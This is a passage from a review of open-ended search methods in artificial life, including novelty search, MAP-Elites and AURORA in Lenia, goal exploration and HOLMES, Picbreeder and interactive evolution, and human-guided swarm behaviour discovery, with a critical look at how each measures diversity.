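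The zeros are theoretical, and the researchers did not report the measure for their baselines. A dull grid can also score above zero. If H reflects how evenly the networks share the grid, seven equal stripes that never move have an H of 1 and compress to almost nothing, so they score close to 1. Static also gets a positive score if some networks hold more cells than others, because the unevenness makes it slightly compressible. With an ideal compressor, L then equals H and the score is H(1 − H), which is 0.21 when H is 0.7. A score of 0.21 therefore does not establish that the spirals and moving bodies are more than static, although they plainly are. A separate measure shows that several networks coexisted in practically every frame, so the search avoided takeovers by a single network.

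Selection also pushed the worlds towards high learning rates and small batches. The learning rate sets how far each update moves a network's weights, and the batch size is the number of samples each update averages over. If the samples are independent, an update from one sample is about 2.8 times as noisy as an update from the default eight. Berdica and colleagues think these settings help because fast, noisy updates keep a world from freezing.

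The same noise can raise the novelty score even when nothing interesting happens. A world whose networks keep switching abruptly between strategies will often produce statistics that are not in the archive. In robot experiments by Doncieux and colleagues, novelty search similarly favoured lineages that moved far in behaviour space. The search is therefore likely to drift towards worlds that keep changing, whether or not they become more lifelike.

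The score offers some protection against pure static, because every network's share then stays much the same from run to run and the archive soon contains similar statistics. The drift is compatible with real discoveries, but part of the rise in the score may come from settings that a researcher could have chosen by hand. Running worlds with high learning rates and small batches from the start, without any selection, would show whether the spirals and amoebas appear anyway. A researcher could also run one world twice from the same state with different random numbers. If the two runs differ from each other as much as they differ from the archive, most of the measured novelty is chance.

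Berdica and colleagues warn that DINOv2 may bring "anthropocentric, natural-image biases" into what counts as novel. A change of texture that would matter in a photograph could raise D considerably, and two worlds whose creatures reproduce differently might get almost the same embedding because they look alike.

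## Searching for diversity in a chosen space of features

Novelty search uses its archive to score new candidates, but other methods treat the archive as the result. They succeed if it ends up with many different outcomes, even if none is remarkable alone. Researchers usually measure this diversity by describing each outcome with a few features, dividing the range of each feature into intervals, and counting how many of the resulting bins contain at least one outcome.

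Suppose a researcher describes Lenia patterns by mass and speed, with ten intervals for each. The collection can score at most 100, one point for each combination. If a creature that copies itself has the same mass and speed as a plain disc already in the collection, finding it adds nothing to the score. The search may still find such a creature, but only by luck, because it looks only for differences in mass and speed.

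### MAP-Elites

Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced MAP-Elites in 2015. It is a quality-diversity method, which means that it looks for many different outcomes and keeps the best one it finds of each kind. The researcher chooses the features and a quality score, and the program works as follows:

1. Divide the behaviour space into bins and place some starting candidates in the bins that match their features.
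2. Pick parents at random from the occupied bins.
3. Alter the parents' parameters to produce offspring.
4. Run each offspring and measure its features and its quality.
5. Put the offspring in the matching bin if that bin is empty or if the offspring has higher quality than the occupant, which it then replaces.
6. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

If the features are mass and speed, and quality means moving steadily, a light, fast creature that scores 0.6 replaces a light, fast one that scores 0.5 but doesn't compete with a heavy, slow one that scores 0.9. Weak candidates can therefore survive and lead to better ones later, if they are the best of their kind. The bins may also limit the damage from candidates that game the quality measure. If Krcah had used bins for body height, the falling poles could have taken over the tall bins while short jumpers kept theirs.

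### Leniabreeder

In *Toward Artificial Open-Ended Evolution within Lenia using Quality-Diversity*, Faldor and Cully (2024) applied MAP-Elites to Lenia in a program called Leniabreeder. Each world has three channels, which are layers of cells that influence one another and appear in pictures as red, green and blue. The search begins with slightly altered copies of *Aquarium*, a soliton Chan had found earlier. It varies the starting state and part of the rule but keeps the rest of *Aquarium*'s rule fixed, so it covers only part of what Lenia can produce.

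Each offspring x combines two parents, x₁ and x₂:

x = x₁ + σ₁ · N(0, I) + σ₂ · (x₂ − x₁) · N(0, 1)

The σ₁ term adds separate random noise to every parameter. The σ₂ term multiplies the difference between the parents by a single random number, which moves the offspring along the line through both of them. If the parents have the same value for a parameter, only the σ₁ term can change it.

Faldor and Cully tried five combinations of features and quality score. The percentages are medians over ten runs:

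| Features | Quality score | Bins filled |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | High average speed | 38.5% |
| Colour | High average mass | 39.8% |
| Colour | Large changes in mass | 39.0% |
| Mass and speed | Steady heading | 52.2% |
| Heading and speed | Steady mass | 42.7% |

Each collection had room for 32,768 patterns, and even the emptiest held about 12,600. The meaning of "quality" varies between experiments, with one rewarding patterns whose mass swings widely and another rewarding patterns whose mass hardly changes. In one case, patterns in the same colour bin competed for the highest mass, but this score probably had very little effect on which ones were kept. As the paper defines the measures, a pattern's three colour values add up to its mass, apart from a constant factor, so patterns in the same bin have nearly the same mass.

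The percentages also depend on where the researchers put the edges of the grid. They call their limits for mass and speed arbitrary but reasonable. The limit for mass is 16, while *Aquarium* has a mass of about 2.4. If no pattern had a mass above 8, cutting off the upper half of the grid would double the coverage with the same set of patterns. The paper gives no coverage for random search on the same grids, so it is hard to tell how much of the variety came from MAP-Elites.

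None of the five scores reliably prevents a pattern from exploding across the grid or vanishing, so Leniabreeder checks for these failures separately. It gives each pattern some time to develop, then checks every later step of the run and discards the pattern if its mass ever falls below a minimum, rises above a maximum or spreads too widely. Lehman and Stanley proposed this kind of minimal criterion for novelty search. Checking every later step is stricter than checking only the final state. However, the limit on spread could reject a creature that reproduces, because its copies would scatter mass over the grid.

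### Features learned during the search

In its other version, Leniabreeder uses a method called AURORA, which learns the features. A neural network called an autoencoder compresses a small picture of the pattern from 3,072 numbers into a code of 8, then tries to rebuild the picture from the code. Training reduces the difference between the picture and its reconstruction, so the code has to capture the main ways the patterns vary. The program uses the average code over a run as the pattern's features. It keeps retraining the network on the patterns it finds, so the boundaries between kinds of pattern shift during the search.

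The same codes can supply a quality score:

F = −(average distance between the code at each step and the average code)

The highest possible score is zero, which goes to a pattern whose code never changes, such as a motionless blob. The picture stays centred on the pattern, so gliding doesn't lower the score, but pulsing or changing shape does. Faldor and Cully acknowledge that this score penalises patterns that repeat in a cycle.

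In the pictures, the creatures AURORA found appear to vary much more in shape, colour and size than those MAP-Elites found. The average pixel-by-pixel difference between pictures in the collection grew during the search, and grew most with the learned quality score. However, the autoencoder can give the same creature different codes when it faces different ways, so rotated copies can count as separate discoveries, and they also raise the average pixel difference.

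Lorantos and Spector (2025), in *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking*, kept AURORA but replaced the single quality score with a ranking on three measures:

- **Homeostasis** is the steadiness score F.
- **Distinctiveness** is the distance between a pattern's average code and the average for the population.
- **Sparsity** rewards patterns with few close neighbours in the archive. A neighbour with identical features costs one point, and the cost shrinks towards zero with distance.

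One pattern dominates another if it is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. A candidate ranks higher when fewer archived patterns dominate it. A steady but ordinary pattern and a strange but unsteady one can both rank well, because neither dominates the other. A pattern loses its advantage as similar ones enter the archive.

Lorantos and Spector compared this ranking with the steadiness score alone, in 50 runs of each. With the ranking, average mass was 0.73 percent higher and the variance of the codes 0.91 percent higher, while the compressed size of the patterns, a rough measure of complexity, was 1.06 percent lower. All three differences were statistically significant but tiny. The researchers take them as a sign of greater exploration and more modular structure, though a smaller compressed size could also mean that the patterns were slightly simpler. The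 variance is also a weak measure of diversity, because training pushes this type of autoencoder to give its codes a variance near 1 whatever the patterns look like. It was 1.103 with the ranking and 1.093 with the steadiness score alone.

### Goal exploration

Reinke and colleagues adapted their search loop from robotics, where robots use it to learn what effects their movements can have. The loop has no quality score and keeps every outcome. The first 1,000 runs use random parameters. For each later run, the program picks a random point in the behaviour space as the goal and mutates the parameters of the stored run that came closest to that goal. Each run lasts 200 steps, and the search ends after 5,000 runs.

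The goals push the collection outwards even when the program never reaches them. Suppose a single feature runs from 0 to 1, and every stored outcome lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Four out of five random goals will fall outside that range, and for each of them the program mutates one of the two most extreme runs.

The researchers compared four behaviour spaces, and also tried random parameters with no goals at all:

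- **Hand-made:** five measures from Chan's work, covering the pattern's total activity, number of active cells, density, asymmetry and concentration around its centre.
- **Pretrained:** the codes of an autoencoder trained beforehand on 558 patterns, half of them creatures that Chan had identified.
- **Learned online:** the codes of an autoencoder that started with random weights and trained on the search's own discoveries after every 100 runs.
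- **Random:** the codes of an autoencoder that never received any training.

They sorted the final patterns into three classes. A pattern is dead if every cell is exactly 0 or 1. It is an animal if it forms one connected area with at least 80 percent of all activity, doesn't wrap around the grid, and exists at both of the last two steps. Everything else is a non-animal, usually a texture that covers the whole grid. An "animal" need not move, and it could be about to die. The program also wrongly counts as animals some patterns that wrap around the grid across several edges.

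Each method had ten searches of 5,000 runs. Searches using either trained autoencoder found a greater diversity of animals than those using the hand-made features, and about the same diversity of non-animals. The online version did as well as the pretrained one, although it was not trained on any of Chan's creatures. The untrained network did no better than random parameters. Random parameters covered the largest part of the parameter space but produced less varied outcomes than the hand-made or trained features, because many different rules lead to similar patterns.

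Reinke and colleagues attribute the autoencoder's advantage with animals to its inability to record fine texture. Its code of 8 numbers is too short for such detail, so the reconstructions are blurred and the code mostly describes overall shape. Animals differ from one another mainly in shape, while grid-filling patterns differ mainly in texture. In the hand-made space, animals occupied only a few small clusters, so most random goals led the program towards non-animals.

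### Measuring diversity in another chosen space

To compare the methods on a common scale, Reinke and colleagues built a separate space with 13 dimensions. Five were the hand-made features, and the other eight came from an autoencoder trained on 42,500 patterns from all the experiments. They divided each dimension into 7 intervals, giving 7^13 (about 97 billion) bins. A search of 5,000 runs can fill at most 5,000 of them.

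The score depends on the size of the bins. With very small bins, nearly every pattern gets its own, so the score is close to a count of patterns. When the researchers used more than ten intervals per dimension, the ranking of the methods changed in some cases and began to follow the number of animals or non-animals that each had found.

The choice of dimensions matters even more. The scale combines the hand-made features with the same type of autoencoder that two of the competing methods used, so it could favour the differences those methods were already looking for. Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer (2020), in *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems*, tested how well such spaces match a person's idea of diversity. For each space, their program drew 750 random sets of six patterns and picked the set that was most varied by that space's measure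 and the set that was least varied. A person then clicked on the set that looked more diverse. Agreement of 50 percent is what guessing would produce:

| Behaviour space | Compact patterns | Spreading patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Texture frequencies | 50% | 20% |
| Shape of the outline | 98% | 47% |
| Statistics from Chan's work | 59% | 92% |
| Autoencoder, whole grid | 10% | 75% |
| Autoencoder, central patch | 89% | 38% |

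The whole-grid autoencoder closely resembles the one Reinke and colleagues used for scoring. For compact patterns, the person nearly always chose the set that was less varied by its scores. This casts doubt on the claim that searching with learned features produced a greater diversity of animals, at least in the ordinary sense of diversity. The evidence is limited because one person made all the choices, 50 for each entry, and six extreme examples may not represent a collection of thousands. Searching with learned features also produced a higher proportion of animals, and that result doesn't depend on the scoring space.

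### HOLMES

Etcheverry and colleagues also ran goal exploration in each of these five spaces. Each search found great diversity in its own space and little in the others. The search based on texture frequencies produced only vertical stripes, with varied spacing. Its features average over all directions, so rotating the stripes would hardly have changed their feature values. The researchers had meant these features to cover textures in general.

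HOLMES is a program that builds a growing tree of behaviour spaces. It starts with one small autoencoder. When the autoencoder stops getting better at reconstructing the patterns, the program freezes it, sorts the patterns into two groups by the similarity of their codes, and trains a new autoencoder for each group. These groups can split in the same way, so stripes and compact creatures can end up with different sets of features. After 11 splits the tree has 23 networks, 12 of which are at the ends of branches. To choose a goal, the program picks an end branch at random and then a point in that branch's space.

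The researchers compared HOLMES with a single autoencoder that had slightly more parameters in total. The single network's features hardly changed after early training, even though the search kept supplying new patterns. It found a high diversity of compact patterns but did poorly on spreading ones. HOLMES did better than random parameters on both kinds. It could also favour one kind if a user scored the branches after each split, although a program simulated the user in these experiments.

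In a longer search of 15,000 runs, HOLMES found many of Chan's species and some creatures that emit smaller patterns. Chan had left open whether such creatures exist in Lenia. Nobody had set up the search to target them, so finding them is better evidence for the method than a count of bins, although people still had to spot them among the results.

HOLMES makes a search less dependent on one set of features, but the search still depends on the researcher's choices. All its autoencoders receive only the final state, so two creatures that look the same but move differently get the same code. The researchers also measured its success in the two spaces that best matched their human judge's assessments.

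### Moving patterns that survive obstacles

Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*, used goal exploration more narrowly, to find Lenia patterns that keep moving and hold together when they hit obstacles. Their behaviour space had only two features, the coordinates of the pattern's centre of mass after 50 steps. One channel contains the obstacles, and a fixed rule removes any matter that enters them. The creature forms in another channel, where the search can change the rule and the starting pattern. The creature has no sensors, so an obstacle can affect it only by damaging it.

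The search starts from 40 random sets of parameters and then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a goal position, usually a little beyond the positions reached so far.
2. Copy the stored parameters that came closest to it, and usually mutate them.
3. Run the world with randomly placed obstacles and compare the final state with a disc at the goal position.
4. Use backpropagation to adjust the parameters so that the difference shrinks. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 15 or 125 rounds.
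5. Test the result with 20 new arrangements of obstacles, and store the parameters with the position reached.

The goals form a curriculum, a series of tasks that gradually become harder. The left half of the grid is empty, so a pattern can reach the early goals just by moving. Later goals are in the right half, where the pattern also has to recover from collisions. Small steps help because moving solitons are very sensitive to changes in the parameters.

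The researchers then ran each moving soliton 50 times for 2,000 steps among 24 obstacles. They called it a sensorimotor agent if it survived at least 95 percent of the runs. Ten searches, totalling about 117,000 runs, produced 486 moving solitons, of which 261 passed. Random search with the same budget found 30, of which 20 passed.

Goal exploration was therefore much better than random search at finding moving solitons, but those it found were no more likely to be robust. Of these, 54 percent passed, against 67 percent of the few from random search. Goal exploration also found the fastest solitons, including all 91 that exceeded a speed of 1 among obstacles. The 486 solitons are not independent discoveries, because each search built on its earlier results, and many may be variants of the same creature. Still, nine of the ten searches found at least one soliton that passed.

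The new creatures were also faster and more robust than the solitons that people had found for Chan's Lenia papers. This comparison is less fair, because people hadn't selected the older solitons for surviving obstacles, and nobody knows how many worlds they tried in order to find them.

Hamon and colleagues next tested their ten best creatures under 45 conditions that the search had not used, and they describe the results in more detail in a preprint with the same title (Hamon, Etcheverry et al., 2024). The creatures nearly always survived among as many as 48 obstacles, but fast-moving obstacles often killed them. They kept their form when cells updated at random times instead of all at once, and they tolerated moderate noise. Most also worked when the researchers enlarged them or shrank them to a fraction of their size. Many simpler starting patterns, especially small or symmetrical discs,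 failed to grow into the creatures.

When the researchers placed several copies in one grid, some kept their distance and others travelled together. In some collisions, two creatures produced a third. The search had trained each creature alone and had not rewarded these interactions. These ten were the best of hundreds, so the results show what such a search can achieve rather than how the creatures it finds typically behave.

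### Creatures with hidden surroundings

Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, tested four of Chan's creatures in a different way. They hid parts of the grid, so that nearby cells received no information from them. Normally each cell responds to a weighted average U of its surroundings. With hidden regions, the average covers only the visible part:

U = [ K ∗ (A · (1 − B)) ] / [ K ∗ (1 − B) ]

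B is 1 in hidden cells and 0 elsewhere. If 30 percent of a cell's kernel weight falls on hidden cells, the program divides the sum over the visible cells by 0.7, so hidden cells do not count as empty.

The researchers started each creature in 360 directions in each of ten environments. *Orbium*, the small glider described earlier, usually turned away from hidden regions and survived longest on average. It began to turn before its body reached them, because its cells respond to surroundings some distance away. Cool and colleagues call this avoidance agnosiophobia, or fear of the unknown. Two other creatures often travelled along the edges of the hidden regions, and one of these sometimes collapsed into a pulsing shape and then moved off in the opposite direction. The fourth usually died on contact.

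To find out how it works, they hid a small square at each point of each creature's body. The creature turned away from the side with the hidden square. The points that caused the sharpest turns lay next to points where a hidden square killed the creature or permanently changed its form. The creature turned sharply only when it became badly distorted and took a long time to recover.

The researchers explain this using an attractor, a set of states to which a system returns after a small disturbance. For these creatures, the attractor includes the same body facing in any direction, so a damaged creature can recover its shape without recovering its heading. In three of the four species, damage from a hidden region usually leaves the creature facing away from that region. This result depends on the species' particular rules, and Cool and colleagues note that it could have been otherwise.

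### Whether survival shows agency

Hamon and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. They define a sensorimotor agent as something that forms its own body, maintains it, and behaves functionally towards its surroundings. The creatures that passed their tests clearly meet the first two conditions. The evidence for the third is weaker, because a creature survives a test if it is still a single stable soliton at the end, even if it never got past an obstacle. Separate speed measurements provide some support, since the fastest creatures did keep moving. In the preprint, they concede that several of their analyses are "empirical estimations or subjective".

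In goal exploration, the goals belong to the search program, so the creatures lack goals of their own, which many people would also expect an agent to have. Once training ends, a creature has no information about any target position and keeps moving. The researchers did get some creatures to follow a disc of new material, but they did this by searching for a local rule that would produce the attraction and checking the candidates by eye.

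Cool and colleagues discuss Francis Heylighen's definition, under which a system is goal-directed to the extent that it returns to its attractor after a disturbance. *Orbium* would then have the goal of keeping its shape. But a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl would also be goal-directed. Heylighen excludes such cases by requiring a system to be far from equilibrium, which in physics means it needs a continuing flow of energy. Lenia has no energy, so this rule excludes its creatures too. Cool and colleagues would prefer a continuous scale of goal-directedness, with the ball near one end, but they leave open whether anyone can build one.

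Their results also make it harder to treat steering as a sign of goals. Nobody selected *Orbium* for avoiding hidden regions, and its turns follow from the way its body recovers from damage. This explanation arguably doesn't rule out agency, since a complete explanation of an animal's behaviour would also mention only physical causes. But the tests reward only survival and movement, so a pattern can pass them whether or not it has goals.

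## People as judges of what is interesting

A researcher who can't define a score or decide which features matter can still look at the results and pick the good ones. In interactive evolution, a program displays a set of variants, a person picks one or more, and the program breeds the next set from the picks. The person's choice replaces the fitness function, so the method suits Ronald and Sipper's designer, who can only promise to recognise success on sight.

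### From biomorphs to Picbreeder

The idea goes back to Richard Dawkins's book *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), which describes a program for breeding simple drawings called biomorphs. Dawkins wanted to illustrate how evolution works, but others soon used the method to breed pictures, music and police sketches of faces. Karl Sims, who evolved the swimming and falling block creatures, also built museum exhibits in which visitors chose which images would reproduce.

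People quickly tire of judging results, and a typical session lasts only 10 to 20 generations. Picbreeder, a website that Kenneth Stanley and his students built at the University of Central Florida, got round the problem by letting each user continue where another had stopped. Stanley compares it to Dawkins's biomorphs "on steroids" in *The Picbreeder Experiment*.

A small network of mathematical functions draws each Picbreeder image. For every point, the network receives the x and y coordinates and the distance from the centre, and returns a colour. The choice of functions makes certain regular patterns more likely. A bell curve gives the same value for x and −x, so it tends to produce symmetry, while a sine wave produces repetition. The networks evolve by NEAT, the method Lehman and Stanley used for their maze robots.

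On the website Picbreeder, a user saw 15 images, selected the most appealing, and got 15 new ones bred from the selection. When satisfied, the user published an image, and anyone could then breed from a copy of it while the original stayed on the site. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) reports that the site opened in August 2007 and had more than 7,500 published images three years later. The average image had taken 20 generations in its own session and 151 in total, counting those of its ancestors. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) uses a surviving dataset of 9,758 published images with their ancestry, and says that the site closed around 2016.

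The networks don't produce recognisable images by themselves. Secretan and colleagues had a program select images at random for about as many generations as users did, and the images they show from this test have structure but resemble nothing familiar. Users bred faces, fish, landscapes and planets.

It is less clear that long lines of descent made the images better. Of the 763 images in the site's top-rated category, 98 percent took more than 20 generations, which is more than one person would usually manage. But the top-rated images averaged 154 generations, hardly more than the average for all published images, and among rated images the number of generations barely correlated with the rating (0.09).

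### Ancestors that look nothing like their descendants

According to an article carried by the Society of Petroleum Engineers, Stanley was playing with Picbreeder in 2007 when an image of an alien turned into a race car. Earle and colleagues trace the published ancestors of a Picbreeder car and find a face, then an eye, then a frog. The site's best-known image, a skull, had ancestors that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Users chose these earlier images because they liked them, and could not have known what would evolve from them.

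Woolley and Stanley tested whether a search could find such images again if it aimed at them. They took six images from Picbreeder and used the site's network code and breeding method, but replaced the user with a score for resemblance to the target. The score compared each pixel's brightness and the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels. Each run had a population of 150 instead of 15 and could last 30,000 generations. A run succeeded if the average error fell below 5.75 percent.

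| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs | Functions in original | Average functions when re-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 of 20 | 6 | 19.5 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 7 | 20.3 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 10 | 18 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 | 9 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 | 25 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 | 23 | – |

Woolley and Stanley attribute the failures to deception. The early ancestors of the Eye look nothing like an eye, so a search that selects for resemblance discards them, and a more accurate measure of resemblance would score them even lower. The one run that reached the Eye went through images that increasingly resembled it and took 4,840 generations.

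The failures on the Simple target need a different explanation. Six of the 20 runs failed, even though the target came from the first generation on Picbreeder and so had no unlikely ancestors for the search to miss. When the researchers supplied the right network structure and let only the connection weights change, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. This fits their other argument, that a search for resemblance builds a picture by adding functions that each correct one part of it. The successful networks were also much larger than the originals.

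The comparison between users and the automated search is less fair than it looks. The skull's line of descent took 74 generations of 15 images, or 1,110 images, while a single automated run tried up to 4.5 million. But by the time Secretan and colleagues wrote, Picbreeder's users had gone through more than 140,000 generations, or about two million images. None of them had to produce that particular skull, which became a target only because it had turned up. Woolley and Stanley themselves say that users who arrive with a specific image in mind often get frustrated, and that breeding the skull again by hand is virtually impossible. People are apparently no better than the program at reaching a fixed target like this, but they were good at noticing when something good had appeared.

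Woolley and Stanley accept that Picbreeder found the skull image only once. They see its real result as a steady supply of interesting images, and they think researchers should judge a search by the variety of its discoveries rather than by whether it can repeat one.

Other methods have since done better with fixed targets. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) rearranged the skull's network into regular layers, gave it random weights, and trained it by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight to reduce the error. The resulting image looked identical to the original skull. Training failed on the original, irregular layout. The image can therefore be reached with a fixed target, although this network's layout came from one that users had already evolved.

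The site's ratings offer separate evidence about stepping stones. Top-rated images had an average of 0.37 top-rated children, compared with 0.09 for all images. Those averages imply that about 280 of the 763 top-rated images had a top-rated parent, while nearly 400 had a parent that was not top-rated. If the site had allowed breeding only from top-rated images, it would have lost more than half of the later ones. However, many of the parents that were not top-rated may have lacked votes, since an image needed three ratings to qualify and the average image received 1.4.

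Picbreeder therefore gives good evidence that useful ancestors can look unlike their descendants, and that people will keep them for other reasons. It can't show how common this is elsewhere, because the site's history happened only once and its records leave out the sessions that users abandoned. Images worth naming may also have been unusually easy to find on Picbreeder. The three most common tags were "Face", "Eye" and "Alien", and people readily see a face in any symmetrical blob with two spots. A search through Lenia, where most worlds die or fill the grid, may offer far fewer intermediate patterns that people would want to keep.

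### Chan's catalogue of Lenia creatures

Interactive evolution has nevertheless worked well in Lenia. Chan used it to find many of the more than 400 species in the catalogue, and gives four criteria for keeping a pattern: survival, long-term stability, aesthetic appeal and novelty. A program could check survival and perhaps stability, but Chan judged aesthetic appeal and novelty by eye.

Chan worked in several ways:

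- **Random starts.** Scatter random patches over the grid, run the world, and isolate any creature that forms.
- **Changing parameters.** Adjust the rule while a creature is alive, until it dies or turns into something else.
- **Editing by hand.** Flip one side of a creature, enlarge it or combine it with another, then adjust the rule until the result is stable.
- **Automatic exploration.** Let a program vary the parameters and record whatever survives.

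Some of Chan's judgements would be hard to express as a score. Chan could notice a promising shape that was about to disappear and change the rule to save it. To lengthen a chain-like creature, Chan made growth easier, then reversed the change to stabilise the longer body. The automatic program occasionally found new species, but Chan called it ineffective without some form of pattern recognition and used it only for the simplest kernels.

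Chan assigned creatures to the same species if they looked and behaved alike, had parameter values in the same cluster, followed the same statistical trends, and could be smoothly turned into one another by adjusting the settings. Chan then grouped the species into 18 families, such as the disc-shaped *Orbidae* and the winged *Pterifera*, and described the classification as tentative.

Choosing by eye also missed things. Automated searches later found solitons beyond the edge of Chan's map and creatures that emit smaller patterns. Three of Chan's four methods start, or can start, from a known creature, which makes its relatives easier to find than something entirely different.

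### Human judgements of similarity in robot swarms

People can also judge which outcomes are alike and leave a program to look for ones that differ. Mattson and Brown (2023), in *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, did this with simulated swarms of 24 robots. Each robot has two wheels and a sensor that detects only whether another robot is straight ahead. Four numbers control the whole swarm: the left and right wheel speeds when the sensor detects a robot and when it doesn't. Even so, the robots may gather in a clump, scatter, follow the walls or circle one another.

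The program turns the last 160 frames of each run into a small grey picture of the robots' paths, and a neural network reduces the picture to five numbers. These form the behaviour space for novelty search. The network learns from triplets, each consisting of a picture a, a similar picture p and a different picture n:

loss = max( ‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + m, 0 )

The double bars stand for the distance between two pictures in the behaviour space. The loss is zero once a is closer to p than to n by at least the margin m. At first the program makes its own triplets, using a cropped and rotated copy of a as p and a randomly chosen run as n. A person then looks at some of the pictures and assigns each to a known class or a new one. This makes good use of the person's time, because a few labels yield many triplets. Thirty pictures in three classes of ten give 30 × 9 × 20 = 5,400 triplets.

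Novelty search then explores the space, and the program sorts everything it has found into 12 or 16 groups and returns one example of each. Mattson and Brown compared this with an earlier method that used five hand-made measures, such as average speed and scatter. They also tried robots with a second sensor, which need nine numbers instead of four. The table gives the average number of distinct behaviours among the examples:

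| Method | One sensor | Two sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Random controllers | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Random controllers, filtered | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Hand-made measures | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| Hand-made measures, filtered | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Learned space with human labels | 6.0 | 6.1 |

The filter discards controllers likely to be dull, such as those that make robots spin on the spot or ignore their sensors. It accounts for much of the improvement over random controllers. The learned space also did better than the filtered hand-made measures, but by less than one behaviour on average. The counts include a class called "random", for swarms with no recognisable pattern, and 6.5 of the 16 examples in the two-sensor case still fell into this class.

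It is hard to say how much the human labels contributed. On a test of whether the space put behaviours of the same class closer together, the hand-made measures scored 67.5 percent. The network scored 72.1 percent for two sensors before it received any labels and 74.3 percent after both labelling and filtering, so most of the gain came before a person was involved.

The experiments revealed two behaviours that were new for such simple robots. In one, a ring of robots circles inside a larger ring. In the other, the robots follow a closed path with a dent in it. The method with human labels never found the dented path, which appeared once in 160 random samples and occasionally with the hand-made measures. Mattson and Brown acknowledge that their method assumes the random runs used for training and labelling reflect the real variety of behaviours. People cannot label a behaviour that is too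 rare to appear in those runs.

A follow-up, *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots* (2023), studied swarms whose robots are not all alike. Novelty search with human feedback did 38.8 percent better than random search and 28.15 percent better than Swarm Chemistry, in which a person directly chooses which swarms to breed. It did 91.4 percent better than fully automatic discovery, so the automatic method did worse than random search. The paper suggests that novelty search kept pursuing incoherent behaviours that looked dull to a person but had distinctive features. The same weakness leads novelty search to reward static.

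Human labels may not be the only way to improve on hand-made measures. In *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning*, Mattson and Brown (2025) dropped the labels and used a network that learned without human feedback. They report that it represented the possible behaviours more accurately than hand-made measures did, and they ran the discovered behaviours on real robots.

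### Constraints that a user can revise

*Complex System Exploration with Interactive Human Guidance* (Morel, Moulin-Frier and Barla, 2025) lets the user state a preference as an explicit constraint on the final image, for example that between 30 and 40 percent of it should be dark. The program marks each stored run as wanted or unwanted. If the user changes the constraint during the search, the program only has to mark the runs again, and the search continues with everything it has already found.

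The search is a form of goal exploration in a behaviour space of general image features. When the program looks for the stored run closest to its goal, it considers either all the runs or only the wanted ones, with equal probability. The aim is to find many different patterns that satisfy the constraint, called constrained diversity, while keeping the general variety that users may need if they change their minds. The program also measures closeness on three randomly chosen features out of ten, so that the same few features don't always decide which run is nearest.

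They tested the method on Lenia and on Gray-Scott, a simulation of two chemicals that spread and react to form spots and stripes. The search varied 41 parameters in Lenia but only two in Gray-Scott: the rate at which one chemical enters and the rate at which the other is removed. The constraint required active cells to fill 60 to 70 percent of the grid. After 250 random runs, these shares of the patterns satisfied it:

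| Search | Gray-Scott | Lenia |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 0.68% | 8.33% |
| Goal exploration | 5.35% | 11.7% |
| Three random features | 5.6% | 10.99% |
| Three random features and coin flip | 13.66% | 19.46% |

The full method also found a greater diversity of wanted patterns than the others, and its general diversity was almost the same as that of the version without the coin flip. It produced a wanted pattern about every 3 seconds in Gray-Scott and every 4.3 seconds in Lenia, fast enough for someone to watch and respond. General diversity fell when the program always bred from wanted runs, and the diversity of wanted patterns fell when it never favoured them.

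These tests used a fixed constraint in place of a person, so they show that the search can follow a preference, but not that people would revise their constraints sensibly or find more interesting patterns by doing so. The user must also express the preference as something a program can measure, which is easy for how much of a grid is filled but hard for "looks alive". Morel and colleagues concede that intuitive constraints can't capture every preference, and suggest letting users label examples instead.

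### The limits of choosing by eye

People who choose images by appearance may know little about what produces them. The two skulls that Kumar and colleagues compared look the same, but their networks work differently. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network may open the mouth or make the skull wink, while such changes in the network trained by gradient descent mostly smear the image. A user could not tell from the images which skull would be better to breed from. This matters even more for artificial life, where the picture is only a sign of what the researcher wants. Researchers would have to test an attractive Lenia creature to find out whether it falls apart at the first obstacle.

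People's taste shifts as they search. A Picbreeder user who sees an egg turn into something like a teapot can start looking for teapots. The freedom to change goals is one of the method's strengths, but it makes two searches hard to compare, because each user's standard changes during the search. Familiarity can change the standard too, as when flocking in Boids stopped surprising people.

Different judges may want different things. The Living Image Project, another website for breeding pictures, asked its users to vote and bred a new generation after every 300 votes. In 14 months it collected 8,346 votes and completed 25 generations. Secretan and colleagues say that its users had no way to coordinate their choices, so the images could hardly develop into anything recognisable. Picbreeder avoided this conflict by giving each user a separate branch, but an image then counted as a success if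 it interested a single person. Picbreeder's collective taste also depended on a few enthusiasts. One user published more than 2,500 images, and the ten most active users published over half of the top-rated ones.

The hardest limit to overcome is how fast people can judge. Someone who chose from 15 images every ten seconds would see 5,400 an hour, and would need nearly five weeks without sleep to look at the 4.5 million in one of Woolley and Stanley's longest runs. Judging simulated worlds takes even longer, because a single picture doesn't show how a creature moves. Earle and colleagues have since used vision-language models, which can run without breaks, to choose images in a copy of Picbreeder.

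## Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model learns from pictures and text that people put online, so it may reproduce some of their judgement. It can also rate pictures far faster than a person can. A researcher can ask for "a caterpillar" in ordinary words instead of working out a formula for one. But a search may raise the model's score without producing anything a person would call a caterpillar.

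### How CLIP compares pictures with text

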